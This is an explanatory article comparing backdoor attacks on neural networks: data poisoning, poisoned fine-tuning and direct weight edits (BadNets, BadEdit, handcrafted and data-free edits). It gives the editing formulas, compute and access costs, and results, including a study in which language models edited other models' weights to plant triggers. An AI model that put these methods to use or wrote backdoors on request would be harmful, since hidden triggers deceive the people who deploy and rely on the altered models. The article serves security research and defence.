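# What it takes to backdoor a model by editing its weights, compared with poisoning its data

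## Three ways to implant a backdoor, and what each one costs

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network behaves as its users expect. The behaviour is usually stored in the network's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine the output for each input. Unless attackers add extra components to the network, they have to change its weights, either by influencing training or by altering the weights afterwards.

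The standard image example is *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained a detector of US traffic signs on data in which some stop signs had a small picture added and were labelled "speed limit". When the picture was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the detector classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. When they photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

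Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a language model to continue a passage in English unless a trigger appeared, and to switch to German if one did. In other runs, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The researchers chose these behaviours because they could measure them during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. An attacker would probably prefer a different behaviour, for example a model that stops refusing requests when the trigger appears. The researchers tested that as well, during fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training that adapts the model to a task or a style of answering.

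### What counts as success

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor by comparing two models. Write f₀ for the normal model and f for the backdoored one. Let x be an ordinary input with correct answer y, let x' be the same input with the trigger added, and let y* be the answer the attacker wants. Then:

f(x) = f₀(x) = y

f(x') = y*, whereas f₀(x') = y

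The first line keeps the backdoor hidden, because the model's behavior on ordinary inputs doesn't change. The second line is the attack. Its last part, that the normal model ignores the trigger, distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

For images, *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) defines the triggered input as x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ, where Δ is the trigger pattern and m is a mask that is 1 on the pixels the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere. In text, the attacker usually adds the trigger by inserting a word or phrase. Some triggers already appear in text that other people write, so the attacker doesn't have to insert them. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a backdoor that made a model rate every review containing a certain name as positive.

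No real backdoor satisfies these equations on every input, so researchers report two percentages. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Neither percentage is much use alone. For example, a detector that called every sign a speed limit would have a perfect attack success rate, but any buyer who tested it would reject it for its low clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues assume a buyer who checks the model on held-out data and accepts it only if its accuracy is above a set level.

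Average accuracy can hide a larger drop in one class, though. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

The two terms also mean different things in different studies. In the language-switching experiments of Souly and colleagues, clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch language. This measures whether the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, not whether the model still performs well in general. For gibberish, they report the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, instead of a percentage, and they count an increase above 50 as a successful attack. An attack success rate of 95% may therefore mean quite different things in two papers.

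### The three routes

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) sorts backdoor attacks into three groups: those that only poison the training data, those that poison the data and also interfere with the training, and those that modify the model directly without poisoned data. To compare what these attacks require, it helps to narrow the second group to attackers who run the training, as in most experiments.

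In data-only poisoning, the attacker writes examples that pair the trigger with the wanted behaviour and plants them where the victim will collect training data. The victim trains the model and pays for the computing. The attacker changes only part of the data and doesn't handle the model directly. The poison count (the number of planted examples) and the poisoning rate (their share of the training data) describe the attacker's effort.

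In attacker-run poisoned fine-tuning, the attacker takes a copy of the weights, trains it on poisoned examples and passes the result on. The attacker pays for the computing and controls the data, the training settings and the weights, but must still get the victim to use the model.

In a weight edit, the attacker takes a finished model and directly changes chosen parameters, with no training. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) likewise distinguishes attacks that manipulate the training process from attacks that modify an already trained model. The attacker only has to work out the change, and one way to do that is model editing, a family of techniques for computing a small weight change that alters one association and leaves the rest of the model nearly as it was. Planting a backdoor by changing weights directly is an old idea by the standards of the field. Gu and colleagues already allowed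 their malicious trainer to set parameters by hand, although their experiments relied mainly on poisoned data, and Hong and colleagues later argued that a backdoor needs no poisoning.

The word "poisoning" doesn't reliably show which route a study has tested. In *BadNets*, a malicious trainer or model uploader produces the weights by training on poisoned data, so the attacker runs the training. Wang and colleagues list it among attacks in which the attacker can corrupt only the data. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say in *Backdoor Learning* that it could happen with a third-party dataset, training platform or model. These descriptions are all defensible, since the same poisoned examples work in each setting. But the settings require very different things of the attacker, so a comparison of what attacks require has to state which setting it covers.

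A fourth route is to tamper with the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed the code that computes the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, so that the victim's own training run created poisoned examples as it went. Their attacker sees neither the data nor the finished model.

### What the computing costs

A rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about 6 × parameters × tokens, counted in arithmetic operations (a token is a word or a piece of one). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive it in two steps. To process a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N per token,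 and for D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues leave the tables that turn tokens into vectors out of N, and they drop the terms that depend on the length of the text the model reads at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, similarly ignores the attention operation, which it says typically takes less than 10% of total compute for the models it covers. It also counts only the parameters that are active for each token, which matters for models that use only part of their weights at a time. Researchers still use this formula to estimate compute. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it to report pretraining compute and warns that real usage varies with the implementation.

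Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. By the rule, that took about 2 × 10²² operations. A machine that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than six years.

An attacker who fine-tunes a finished model of the same size on one million tokens needs about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations under the same rule, or thirteen minutes on the same machine. A weight edit that only requires running the model forward over 100,000 tokens takes under half a minute, at 2N operations per token. Both token counts are illustrative round numbers, and real edits may need further calculation, but the orders of magnitude show that editing reduces an amount of compute that was already small.

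Weight editing saves no computation compared with an attack that only poisons data. The victim does the six machine-years of training, and would have done it anyway, so the attacker may need almost no computation. The attacker does have to write and place the examples, but may not need many. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough. Weight edits therefore take less computation than poisoning only when the poisoner also trains the model.

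### Read access and write access

The larger difference between the routes is what the attacker needs access to. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates an attacker's capabilities from their knowledge. Someone who cannot change a model may still gain a great deal from knowing its weights. Attacks that assume full knowledge are usually called "white-box".

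NIST blurs this separation in its part on generative AI, where it describes "model control" as the ability to modify parameters and gives openly accessible weights and public fine-tuning interfaces as examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines white-box parameter access as both reading and modifying the weights. For backdoors, this combines two things that differ greatly in difficulty.

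Read access is the ability to see or download the weights, and anyone can have it for an openly published model. Write access is the ability to change the copy that the victim will run. Downloading a model doesn't give write access, because the attacker can alter only their own copy. To backdoor the copy the victim runs, the attacker needs either permission to overwrite the victim's file, as an insider or a thief of credentials might have, or a victim who adopts the altered copy. If the victim hired the attacker to train the model, the contract already provides for that adoption. An attacker who uploads a model to a public site has to hope that the victim downloads it.

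A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights without having access to them. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a version of its model on them. The changes affect only the customer's version, not the model that everyone else uses. An attacker can also supply only some of a model's weights in the form of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users add to a model they already have. Li, Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a backdoored adapter for others to download and merge.

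An attacker who only poisons data needs neither read nor write access to the model's weights. An attacker who fine-tunes the model or edits its weights ordinarily needs read access to make the backdoor, and either write access or someone willing to adopt the altered model to deliver it. Fine-tuning and weight editing therefore differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the altered weights, which reach a victim in almost the same way. Readers can easily miss this similarity in papers that compare the two methods.

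Control over the model also shifts from defender to attacker along this scale, as Li and colleagues point out in their 2020 survey. A victim who trained on a poisoned dataset can clean the data and retrain, but one who downloaded a backdoored model had no control over its training and can at best try to repair it.

### Where each route can enter

Several parties handle a model between the collection of its training data and its use. The table covers a language model that its developer pretrains, fine-tunes and publishes. Quantization, in the sixth row, means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory.

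| Stage | Data-only poisoning | Attacker-run poisoned fine-tuning | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Enters through web pages or contributed examples | No entry | No entry |
| Pretraining | Takes effect as the victim trains | No entry: it needs a trained model to start from | Possible for someone who can overwrite saved versions |
| Fine-tuning | Enters through example answers or human ratings | Enters if the victim hires the attacker to do the tuning | Possible for someone who can overwrite saved versions |
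| Storage | No entry | A tuned file replaces the original; needs write access | An edited file replaces the original; needs write access |
| Publication | No entry | Attacker uploads a tuned model or adapter | Attacker uploads an edited model |
| Conversion or quantization | Only if the conversion involves more training | Attacker offers a converted copy of a tuned model | Open to whoever makes the converted file |
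| Serving | Only if the operator keeps training on user data | A tuned model replaces the running one; needs write access | Attacker changes the running model; needs write access |

Attackers have the most opportunity during data collection. Publishers of some large datasets distribute a list of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people, often outside contractors. Souly and colleagues think an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, but note that the feasibility is less well studied.

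A backdoor planted early in training has to survive the later stages. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layers of their backdoored US sign detector on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user might. The trigger no longer forced a chosen answer, but it still reduced accuracy from 74.9% on clean Swedish signs to 61.6% on marked ones. A detector that had never been backdoored scored 72.7% and 70.2%. They then strengthened the effect by scaling up the weights that fed the neurons responding to the trigger, before the retraining. One such scaling lowered accuracy on marked signs to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean ones to 68.3%. This shows that an attacker who holds the model can combine data poisoning with direct weight edits.

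Training has normally finished by the time a model is stored, so an attacker can no longer plant data. From then on, the risk depends on who can replace a file. Conversion deserves more suspicion than it tends to get, because the person who does it writes a complete new set of weights, and users often get a quantized model from someone other than the original developer. The new file is supposed to differ from the original in nearly every number, so users can't verify it by checking that the two are identical.

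Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention earlier work in which the attacker modifies the model while it is being served. This is the most demanding form of write access, since the attacker must get into the victim's running system. To activate the backdoor during serving, an attacker using any of the three routes must still find a way to get the trigger into the model's input, unless it turns up in ordinary inputs.

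## Experiments that ran both routes on the same model

Three studies each put a backdoor into the same network twice, once by training on poisoned examples and once by changing the weights directly. Hong and colleagues worked with image classifiers. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, openly published language models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, November 2026), general-purpose language models did the editing.

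In each of the three studies, the best edits worked about as well as poisoned training, and BadEdit took far less time. But the poisoner in these comparisons always has the weights and runs the training, so the studies' ratios compare two methods that need the same access. None of the studies compared editing weights with planting examples in data that a victim collects.

### Strengthening a path from the trigger to the answer

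A trained classifier has many neurons that it barely uses. Hong and colleagues found them by switching neurons off one at a time and checking whether accuracy fell. Some of these spare neurons respond slightly differently when the trigger is in the picture. The attacker changes the weights leading into them until their responses to triggered and ordinary pictures hardly overlap, and repeats this in the following layers. Finally, the attacker increases the weights that connect these neurons to the score for the target class. On an ordinary picture, the chosen neurons stay nearly inactive and barely change the score.

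Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker could build any condition this way, because single neurons can act as logic gates. For example, a neuron that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1, is an AND gate: it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Other weights and offsets give OR and NOT. In a real network, the neurons already serve other functions, so much of the method consists of finding places where a change does little harm.

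The attacker needs the weights and between 50 and 250 ordinary images to run through the network, which don't have to come from the training set. Hong and colleagues tried the method on images of digits (MNIST and SVHN), ten classes of objects (CIFAR-10), and faces of public figures. For comparison, they also trained networks on data with 5–20% of the images poisoned. Every edited network reached at least 96% attack success and lost at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The poisoned networks did about as well. On the faces, for example, the edited network had 99% accuracy and 99% attack success, and the poisoned one had 98% and 97%.

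Hong and colleagues left out combinations where the trigger didn't suit the images or where both attacks failed, so their figures for ResNet-18, a standard image network, cover only one of four triggers. For ResNet-18, the face network and the smaller convolutional network for CIFAR-10, they also let the attacker adjust the trigger by gradient steps to make the network react to it more strongly. An attacker who needs a particular trigger, such as an object that already appears in people's photographs, can't adjust it this way.

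The largest reduction that Hong and colleagues claim is in the number of examples needed. On CIFAR-10, their edit reached 100% success with 50 images, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. These numbers count different things, since the 1,000 are poisoned images mixed into a training set, while the 50 are images the attacker runs through a trained network to see how its neurons respond. The attacker can do without the rest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images only because someone has already trained the network on them.

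Hong and colleagues ran these attacks on one quad-core laptop, where an edit took a few minutes on the standard networks and an hour on the face network. They conclude that editing takes less computation than poisoning, but they don't compare their times with training times. The claim is easy to believe for a network that the poisoner must train from scratch. It is less obvious for the face network, where ordinary training was also a small job because it only adjusted the last layer of an existing network on fewer than 6,500 images.

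In their main scenario, the victim pays the attacker to train a model, which also weakens the case that editing saves computation. The attacker has to do the training anyway, and including poisoned images adds almost no work, whereas editing the weights is an extra step afterwards. Editing does save computation for the other attackers they describe, who start from a model that someone else trained. One takes a published network and uploads an altered copy, and another is an insider at a company that uses the network.

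### Storing the backdoor as a key and a value

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each update a vector for every token. Each layer contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. The first produces a vector k, and the second, W, turns k into another vector, Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector. Model-editing researchers often treat W as a memory, with k as the key and Wk as the stored value. For example, the key might represent the phrase "CEO of Apple", and the value would carry the information that leads the model to "Tim Cook".

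BadEdit adds the trigger to this memory as a new key, with the attacker's answer as its value. The mathematics comes from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, who designed it to update facts and used it to write 10,000 of them into GPT-J at once. They assume that training has left the original matrix, W₀, with the smallest possible squared error over all the keys it has stored. If the columns of K₀ are those keys and the columns of M₀ are their values, the standard condition for such a least-squares solution is:

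W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ

Someone editing the model wants to add new keys K₁ with chosen values M₁. The new matrix, W₀ + Δ, should therefore minimise the squared error over the old and new pairs together:

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting one equation from the other and solving for the change gives:

Δ = (M₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ

The term M₁ − W₀K₁ is the gap between the values the attacker wants and those the layer now produces. C₀, which the literature calls a covariance matrix, summarises the old keys and keeps the edit from disturbing them. This is easiest to see with a single new key k and a gap r. For any other key q, the layer's output then changes by:

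Δq = r × (kᵀC₀⁻¹q) / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

If q has little in common with k, the numerator is close to zero and the output barely changes. The fraction is close to 1 when q equals k and few old keys point in the same direction, so the edit then closes almost the whole gap. A rare word should therefore be an easier trigger than a common one, and Li and colleagues found that it was. On one task, the triggers "love" and "beautiful" succeeded around 90% of the time at best, while several rare words reached 100%. Li and colleagues suspect a slightly different cause, that the model has learned the common words too well, and in too many uses, to tie them to one answer.

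Editing a fact takes only one key and value, but a trigger word produces a different key in every sentence. Li and colleagues therefore took one key-value pair from each of 15 poisoned sentences. They found each value with a short gradient search for the vector that would make the model give the wanted answer. They also made a matching edit from clean versions of the sentences to preserve the correct answers. The method uses gradients only to adjust one vector per sentence, and the formula then gives the new weights. Full fine-tuning keeps a gradient and further running totals for every weight in the model, which account for much of the memory it uses.

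Li and colleagues compared the resources each method needed on SST-2, a collection of film-review snippets that the model labels as positive or negative. The backdoor made the model answer "negative" whenever the trigger appeared. They ran everything on a single A100 graphics card. The layer-wise baseline in the table trains only the first few layers on the poisoned data.

| Model | Method | Time | GPU memory | Examples | Weights adjusted | Attack success |
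|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Poisoned fine-tuning, whole model | 7,780 s | 60.0 GB | 67,349 | 1.5 billion | 99.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | Poisoned fine-tuning, layer-wise | 4,649 s | 47.9 GB | 67,349 | 92 million | 99.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | BadEdit | 120 s | 10.4 GB | 15 | 31 million | 100% |
| GPT-J | Poisoned fine-tuning, whole model | 16,190 s | 70.0 GB | 67,349 | 6 billion | 99.5% |
| GPT-J | Poisoned fine-tuning, layer-wise | 13,355 s | 54.0 GB | 67,349 | 600 million | 99.1% |
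| GPT-J | BadEdit | 380 s | 31.6 GB | 15 | 200 million | 100% |

On GPT-2 XL, BadEdit was 65 times as fast as fine-tuning the whole model, and on GPT-J it was 43 times as fast. Fine-tuning used about 4,500 times as many examples as BadEdit. It also needed 5.8 times as much memory on GPT-2 XL and 2.2 times as much on GPT-J. BadEdit's speed and memory advantages were both smaller on GPT-J, the larger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

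### The text that the count leaves out

The formula needs C₀, which can't be computed from the weights alone. Meng and colleagues estimate it by running ordinary text through the model and recording the keys that appear. For their main experiments, Li and colleagues reused estimates that Meng's group had already computed from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The 15 examples and 120 seconds don't include that text or the time it took to process.

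*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the omitted step requires 44 million tokens for each edited layer. On an A6000 graphics card, that takes about 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL and 6 hours per layer for GPT-J. BadEdit changes three layers in each model, so an attacker without the saved estimates would spend roughly 4.5 hours on GPT-2 XL, or 18 hours on GPT-J, before making the first edit. Poisoned fine-tuning of the whole model took 2.2 hours for GPT-2 XL and 4.5 hours for GPT-J.

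By this estimate, editing is the slower route. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different graphics cards and a better program could record the keys for all three layers in one pass. But even a single pass at the rate Gupta and colleagues measured would take 1.5 hours for GPT-2 XL and 6 hours for GPT-J, which would remove most or all of the saving.

An attacker can skip most of this work. The matrix in the formula must be invertible, which requires a sample with about as many independent keys as a key has entries. That is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues found that using this minimum made the edits worse, and they recommend ten times as many keys. That is still less than 0.4% of the original 44 million tokens, and it cuts the preparation to minutes. They tested the smaller sample on factual edits, and it may work less well for a backdoor, because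 a backdoor's keys vary much more from sentence to sentence.

The attacker also has to make the estimate only once per model and can reuse it for every later backdoor. So 120 seconds is a reasonable figure for GPT-2 XL, which has a saved estimate, but too low for a newly released model. Leaving the Wikipedia text out of the data count matters much less, because anyone can download it, whereas the 15 examples have to fit the task under attack.

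### What fine-tuning achieves with less data

The fine-tuning baselines in the table need as much scrutiny. Li and colleagues trained them on the whole SST-2 training set, with half of it poisoned, for three passes. They said they did this to raise the baselines' attack success, but it also made fine-tuning very slow. In an earlier test in the same paper, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on smaller amounts of data. The last column shows how much of its score the model lost on CoQA, which tests answering questions about a passage and is unrelated to the film reviews in SST-2.

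| Examples available | Time | Attack success | Relative loss on CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,349 | 2.2 hours | 99.4% | 29% |
| 1,500 | 0.5 hours | 97.4% | 26% |
| 150 | 0.2 hours | 89.5% | 27% |
| 15 | 200 seconds | 73.7% | 25% |

Cutting the data to 15 examples shortens fine-tuning from 7,780 seconds to 200, and switching to BadEdit saves another 80 seconds. Nearly all of the time saved comes from using less data rather than from editing. However, fine-tuning on 15 examples is a much weaker attack. If an attacker would accept 97% success, the fairer comparison is between fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, which takes half an hour, and BadEdit with 15 examples, which takes two minutes, or a fifteenth of the time.

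BadEdit's main advantage is that it needs very few examples and does little damage to the model. GPT-2 XL scored 44.3 on CoQA after being edited with BadEdit, against 44.5 for the untouched model. Fine-tuning on 15 examples was erratic. On GPT-J, it reached 95% success with the film reviews but 0% on AG News, a collection of news articles that the model sorts by topic. BadEdit reached 100% on both.

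Some of the damage in the baselines may be avoidable. Logit anchoring, a baseline that tries to keep the model's outputs close to a clean model's, still lowered GPT-2 XL's CoQA score to 34.6. But as Li and colleagues describe them, the baselines all trained on the target task alone. An attacker who wanted to pass the result off as a good general model would probably mix in other kinds of text. Li and colleagues didn't test that, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself.

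BadEdit's attacker has to guess how the victim will phrase the task, and the attack works less well when the guess is wrong. When Li and colleagues changed the name of the target label from "Negative" to "Bad", the attack's success rate on the film reviews fell from 100% to 61% on GPT-2 XL and to 58% on GPT-J. Rewording the prompt had less effect, and the success rate stayed above 90% on both models.

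A training run takes about as long whether a tenth or half of its examples carry the trigger, but the 50% poisoning rate limits who could carry out the attack. Half of SST-2 is more than 33,000 examples, and an attacker who can only plant data would rarely control half of what a victim collects. Hong and colleagues poisoned 5–20% of their training data, and Wang, Lu and Li poisoned 5% for their two image networks. If the attacker only planted data, the victim would also be the one spending the 7,780 seconds on training.

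### What survives clean fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives a user's further training by fine-tuning their backdoored models on the full clean training set of each task, again for three passes. The table shows attack success after this fine-tuning.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, film reviews | GPT-2 XL, news topics | GPT-J, film reviews | GPT-J, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
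| Poisoned fine-tuning, whole model | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning, layer-wise | 4.8% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| Logit anchoring | 29.3% | 34.7% | 43.7% | 18.0% |
| BadEdit | 100% | 99.9% | 89.3% | 85.1% |

The baselines seem to be the ones trained on only 15 examples, so the difference may be less decisive than it looks. Whole-model fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL had 73.65% success on the film reviews before the clean training, the same as its 15-example result. On the news topics it started from 31%, and on GPT-J from zero, so GPT-J had no working backdoor for the clean training to remove. A backdoor trained on the full dataset might have lasted much longer.

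Hong and colleagues ran a more even test, comparing edited and poisoned networks that both worked well at the start. After five passes of clean training, attack success was 88% to 100% for the edited networks and 82% to 100% for the poisoned ones. The edited network did better in most cases, by up to 6 points, but Hong and colleagues had designed it specifically to resist fine-tuning. With the watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, the poisoned network did better, at 96% against 92%. Image classifiers may differ from language models, but these results suggest that a good part of BadEdit's lead comes from weak baselines.

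### Language models as weight editors

Both the handcrafted edits and BadEdit require a specialised procedure and some data. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li gave a language model another network's weights and a written description of the backdoor they wanted, then left it to work out the edits. The editing model could inspect and alter the weights, and could read the target's vocabulary if the target was a language model or consult public reference material if it was an image network. It had no examples from the task and couldn't run the target or compute gradients. The researchers tested the weights it returned and gave it no feedback.

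They used three target models. The smallest was an MNIST digit classifier with about 235,000 weights, and a white patch in the corner of an image was meant to make it read any digit as a 0. The second was ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, which they trained on CIFAR-10. A similar patch was meant to make it label any image as an aeroplane. The largest was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 494 million weights that sorted AG News articles by topic. The word "flag" at the end of an article was meant to make it choose "Sports".

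The five editors were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi-V3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Tencent's Hy4. For comparison, Wang, Lu and Li fine-tuned each target themselves on poisoned data, poisoning 5% of the training examples for the two image networks. Each cell below gives attack success first and clean accuracy second.

| Editor | Digit classifier | ResNet-18 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
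| None (starting model) | 0.6% / 95.0% | 1.3% / 92.0% | 0.9% / 94.8% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 99.8% / 95.2% | 94.6% / 90.7% | 100% / 94.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 90.5% | 100% / 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 83.5% | 0.9% / 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 85.8% | 0.9% / 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 69.5% | 3.5% / 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% / 95.0% | 1.3% / 91.6% | 1.0% / 94.8% |

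Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. The other four failed to backdoor the language model, and Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also damaged its ordinary accuracy. Hy4 failed on ResNet-18 as well. DeepSeek's edit of ResNet-18 counts as a success only if attack success is the sole measure. It lowered the network's accuracy by more than 22 points and made it label 24% of ordinary images from other classes as aeroplanes.

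The digit classifier was probably too easy a test to show differences between the editing methods. The corners of MNIST images are almost always black, which the network receives as zeros, so weights attached to those pixels do nothing on ordinary inputs. That may be why Astra needed to change only six numbers, and why none of the five edits reduced accuracy. ResNet-18 and Qwen have no similar set of unused weights. Astra changed 83,407 weights in ResNet-18, and the model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

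A small number of changed weights doesn't mean an edit was easy or careful. Among the successful edits of ResNet-18, DeepSeek's changed the fewest weights and did the most harm. On Qwen, Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights and achieved nothing, while Astra changed 119,300. The count is also misleading for the baselines. One poisoned version of Qwen was trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but by the paper's count 97% of the model's weights changed.

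The results also don't show that editing saves computation overall. Poisoned fine-tuning of Qwen needed at most 13.4 GiB of GPU memory, which a single consumer graphics card can supply. Wang, Lu and Li have no matching figure for the edits, and they explicitly decline to claim that editing takes less computation in total. The editor is a large language model far bigger than its target, and it has to read and reason about the weights. An attacker who uses a commercial model as the editor pays the provider for this computation, so it doesn't appear as memory or time on the attacker's own machine.

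They also give no success rate per request, because they don't have complete records of the editing attempts. An attack success of 100% means that one returned model misclassified every triggered test input. It doesn't measure how many requests it took to get that model, or how often an editor refused. Astra did succeed on three versions of Qwen, the original and two that the researchers had fine-tuned on clean news data, which makes a single lucky edit less likely. But all three had the same trigger at the end of the article, and a trigger elsewhere might not work.

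Astra's edits gained little accuracy over poisoned fine-tuning. On Qwen, both routes reached 100% attack success, and the edit kept half a point more clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, the edit had higher attack success but slightly lower clean accuracy. The edits did, however, remove the need for task data, a training set-up and a specialist's knowledge of where to make the change.

### The age and size of the targets

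MNIST images are 28 × 28 pixels and CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32, and researchers have used both datasets for well over a decade. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, several years before BadEdit appeared in 2024. Qwen2.5-0.5B is more recent but has only a third as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, is the largest model for which any of the three studies gives both an editing time and a training time.

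Li and colleagues applied BadEdit to three larger models, Falcon-7B and the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but did not time these edits. They state that success exceeded 95% on every task and model, but their table has one result of 91.6%, for the smaller Llama 2 on factual statements. Their tasks were all short, such as choosing a label or completing a sentence, and they say they did not test longer work such as answering questions about whole documents. With 15 examples, success was high on models of every size they tried, but with between 5 and 11 it was considerably lower on the 13-billion-parameter model than on GPT-2 XL. They infer that larger models need more examples.

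## Studies that reduce what a weight edit needs

BadEdit and the handcrafted edits of Hong and colleagues both need some data and the model's weights, and a victim still has to run the altered file. Other researchers have largely managed to do without the data, the weights or the file, but usually by accepting a new restriction. For example, some attackers can't choose what the trigger looks like, and others must already be running a program on the victim's machine.

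### Doing without data

Hong and colleagues need images to see how a network's neurons respond to the trigger. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a path through the network whose response the attacker can calculate in advance. The attack, DFBA, takes over one neuron in each layer before the output. The first-layer neuron works as a switch. The attacker cuts its connections to every pixel outside the patch where the trigger will go, so the rest of the picture can't affect it. The attacker then sets each trigger pixel to the highest possible value if the neuron's weight for that pixel is positive, and to the lowest otherwise, so no other patch can make the neuron respond more strongly.

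The attacker also shifts the neuron's offset so that its output on the trigger is a small positive number, λ. If wₙ is the weight for pixel n, δₙ the trigger's value there and xₙ the picture's value, the neuron's output on any picture is:

s(x) = max(0, λ − Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)|)

The sum runs over the pixels in the patch. It is zero when the patch matches the trigger exactly, and it quickly exceeds λ as the match gets worse, at which point the neuron outputs zero. The later neurons on the path amplify the switch's output, and the last one raises the score of the target class and lowers the others.

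This formula holds for every picture, so the attacker doesn't need sample pictures to check it. An ordinary picture could still match the trigger by chance, but Cao and colleagues found almost no such pictures in their test sets.

DFBA had a 100% attack success rate on all ten combinations of network and dataset tested. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the eight combinations that used small images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it fell by 2.6 points for the ResNet-50 network and 2.7 for the larger ResNet-101. An edit took less than a second without a graphics card, and editing ResNet-101 took 0.07 seconds on an A100 card.

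The larger accuracy loss on ImageNet probably comes from the attacker's lack of data. Without images, the attacker can't test which neurons matter least to accuracy, so DFBA picks them more or less at random. Cao and colleagues suspect that a random choice does more harm on a complex task.

The attacker can also choose only the position and size of the trigger patch, because the neuron's weights determine its pattern. The method as it stands can't use a yellow sticker or a company logo as the trigger. A printed copy of the right pattern might fail too, since a camera would record slightly different pixel values and the switch tolerates only small differences.

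Cao and colleagues compared DFBA with the handcrafted method of Hong and colleagues on MNIST. DFBA reached 100% attack success with 95.5% clean accuracy, and the handcrafted method reached 94.6% attack success with 95.3% clean accuracy. Cao and colleagues gave the handcrafted method 10,000 images, far more than Hong and colleagues had used, so a lack of data doesn't explain its lower attack success. But the comparison used only one small network, and the difference in clean accuracy is slight.

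DFBA also includes a proof about clean fine-tuning, which Hong and colleagues could only test by experiment. A neuron of this type passes back no gradient when its output is zero, so fine-tuning leaves the whole path unchanged if none of the new training pictures activates the switch.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor in Seconds*, also call their attack data-free, meaning that it doesn't need the original training data. It still uses one picture of the target class. The attack adds a small lookup table to the model and leaves the existing weights alone, so it isn't strictly a weight edit.

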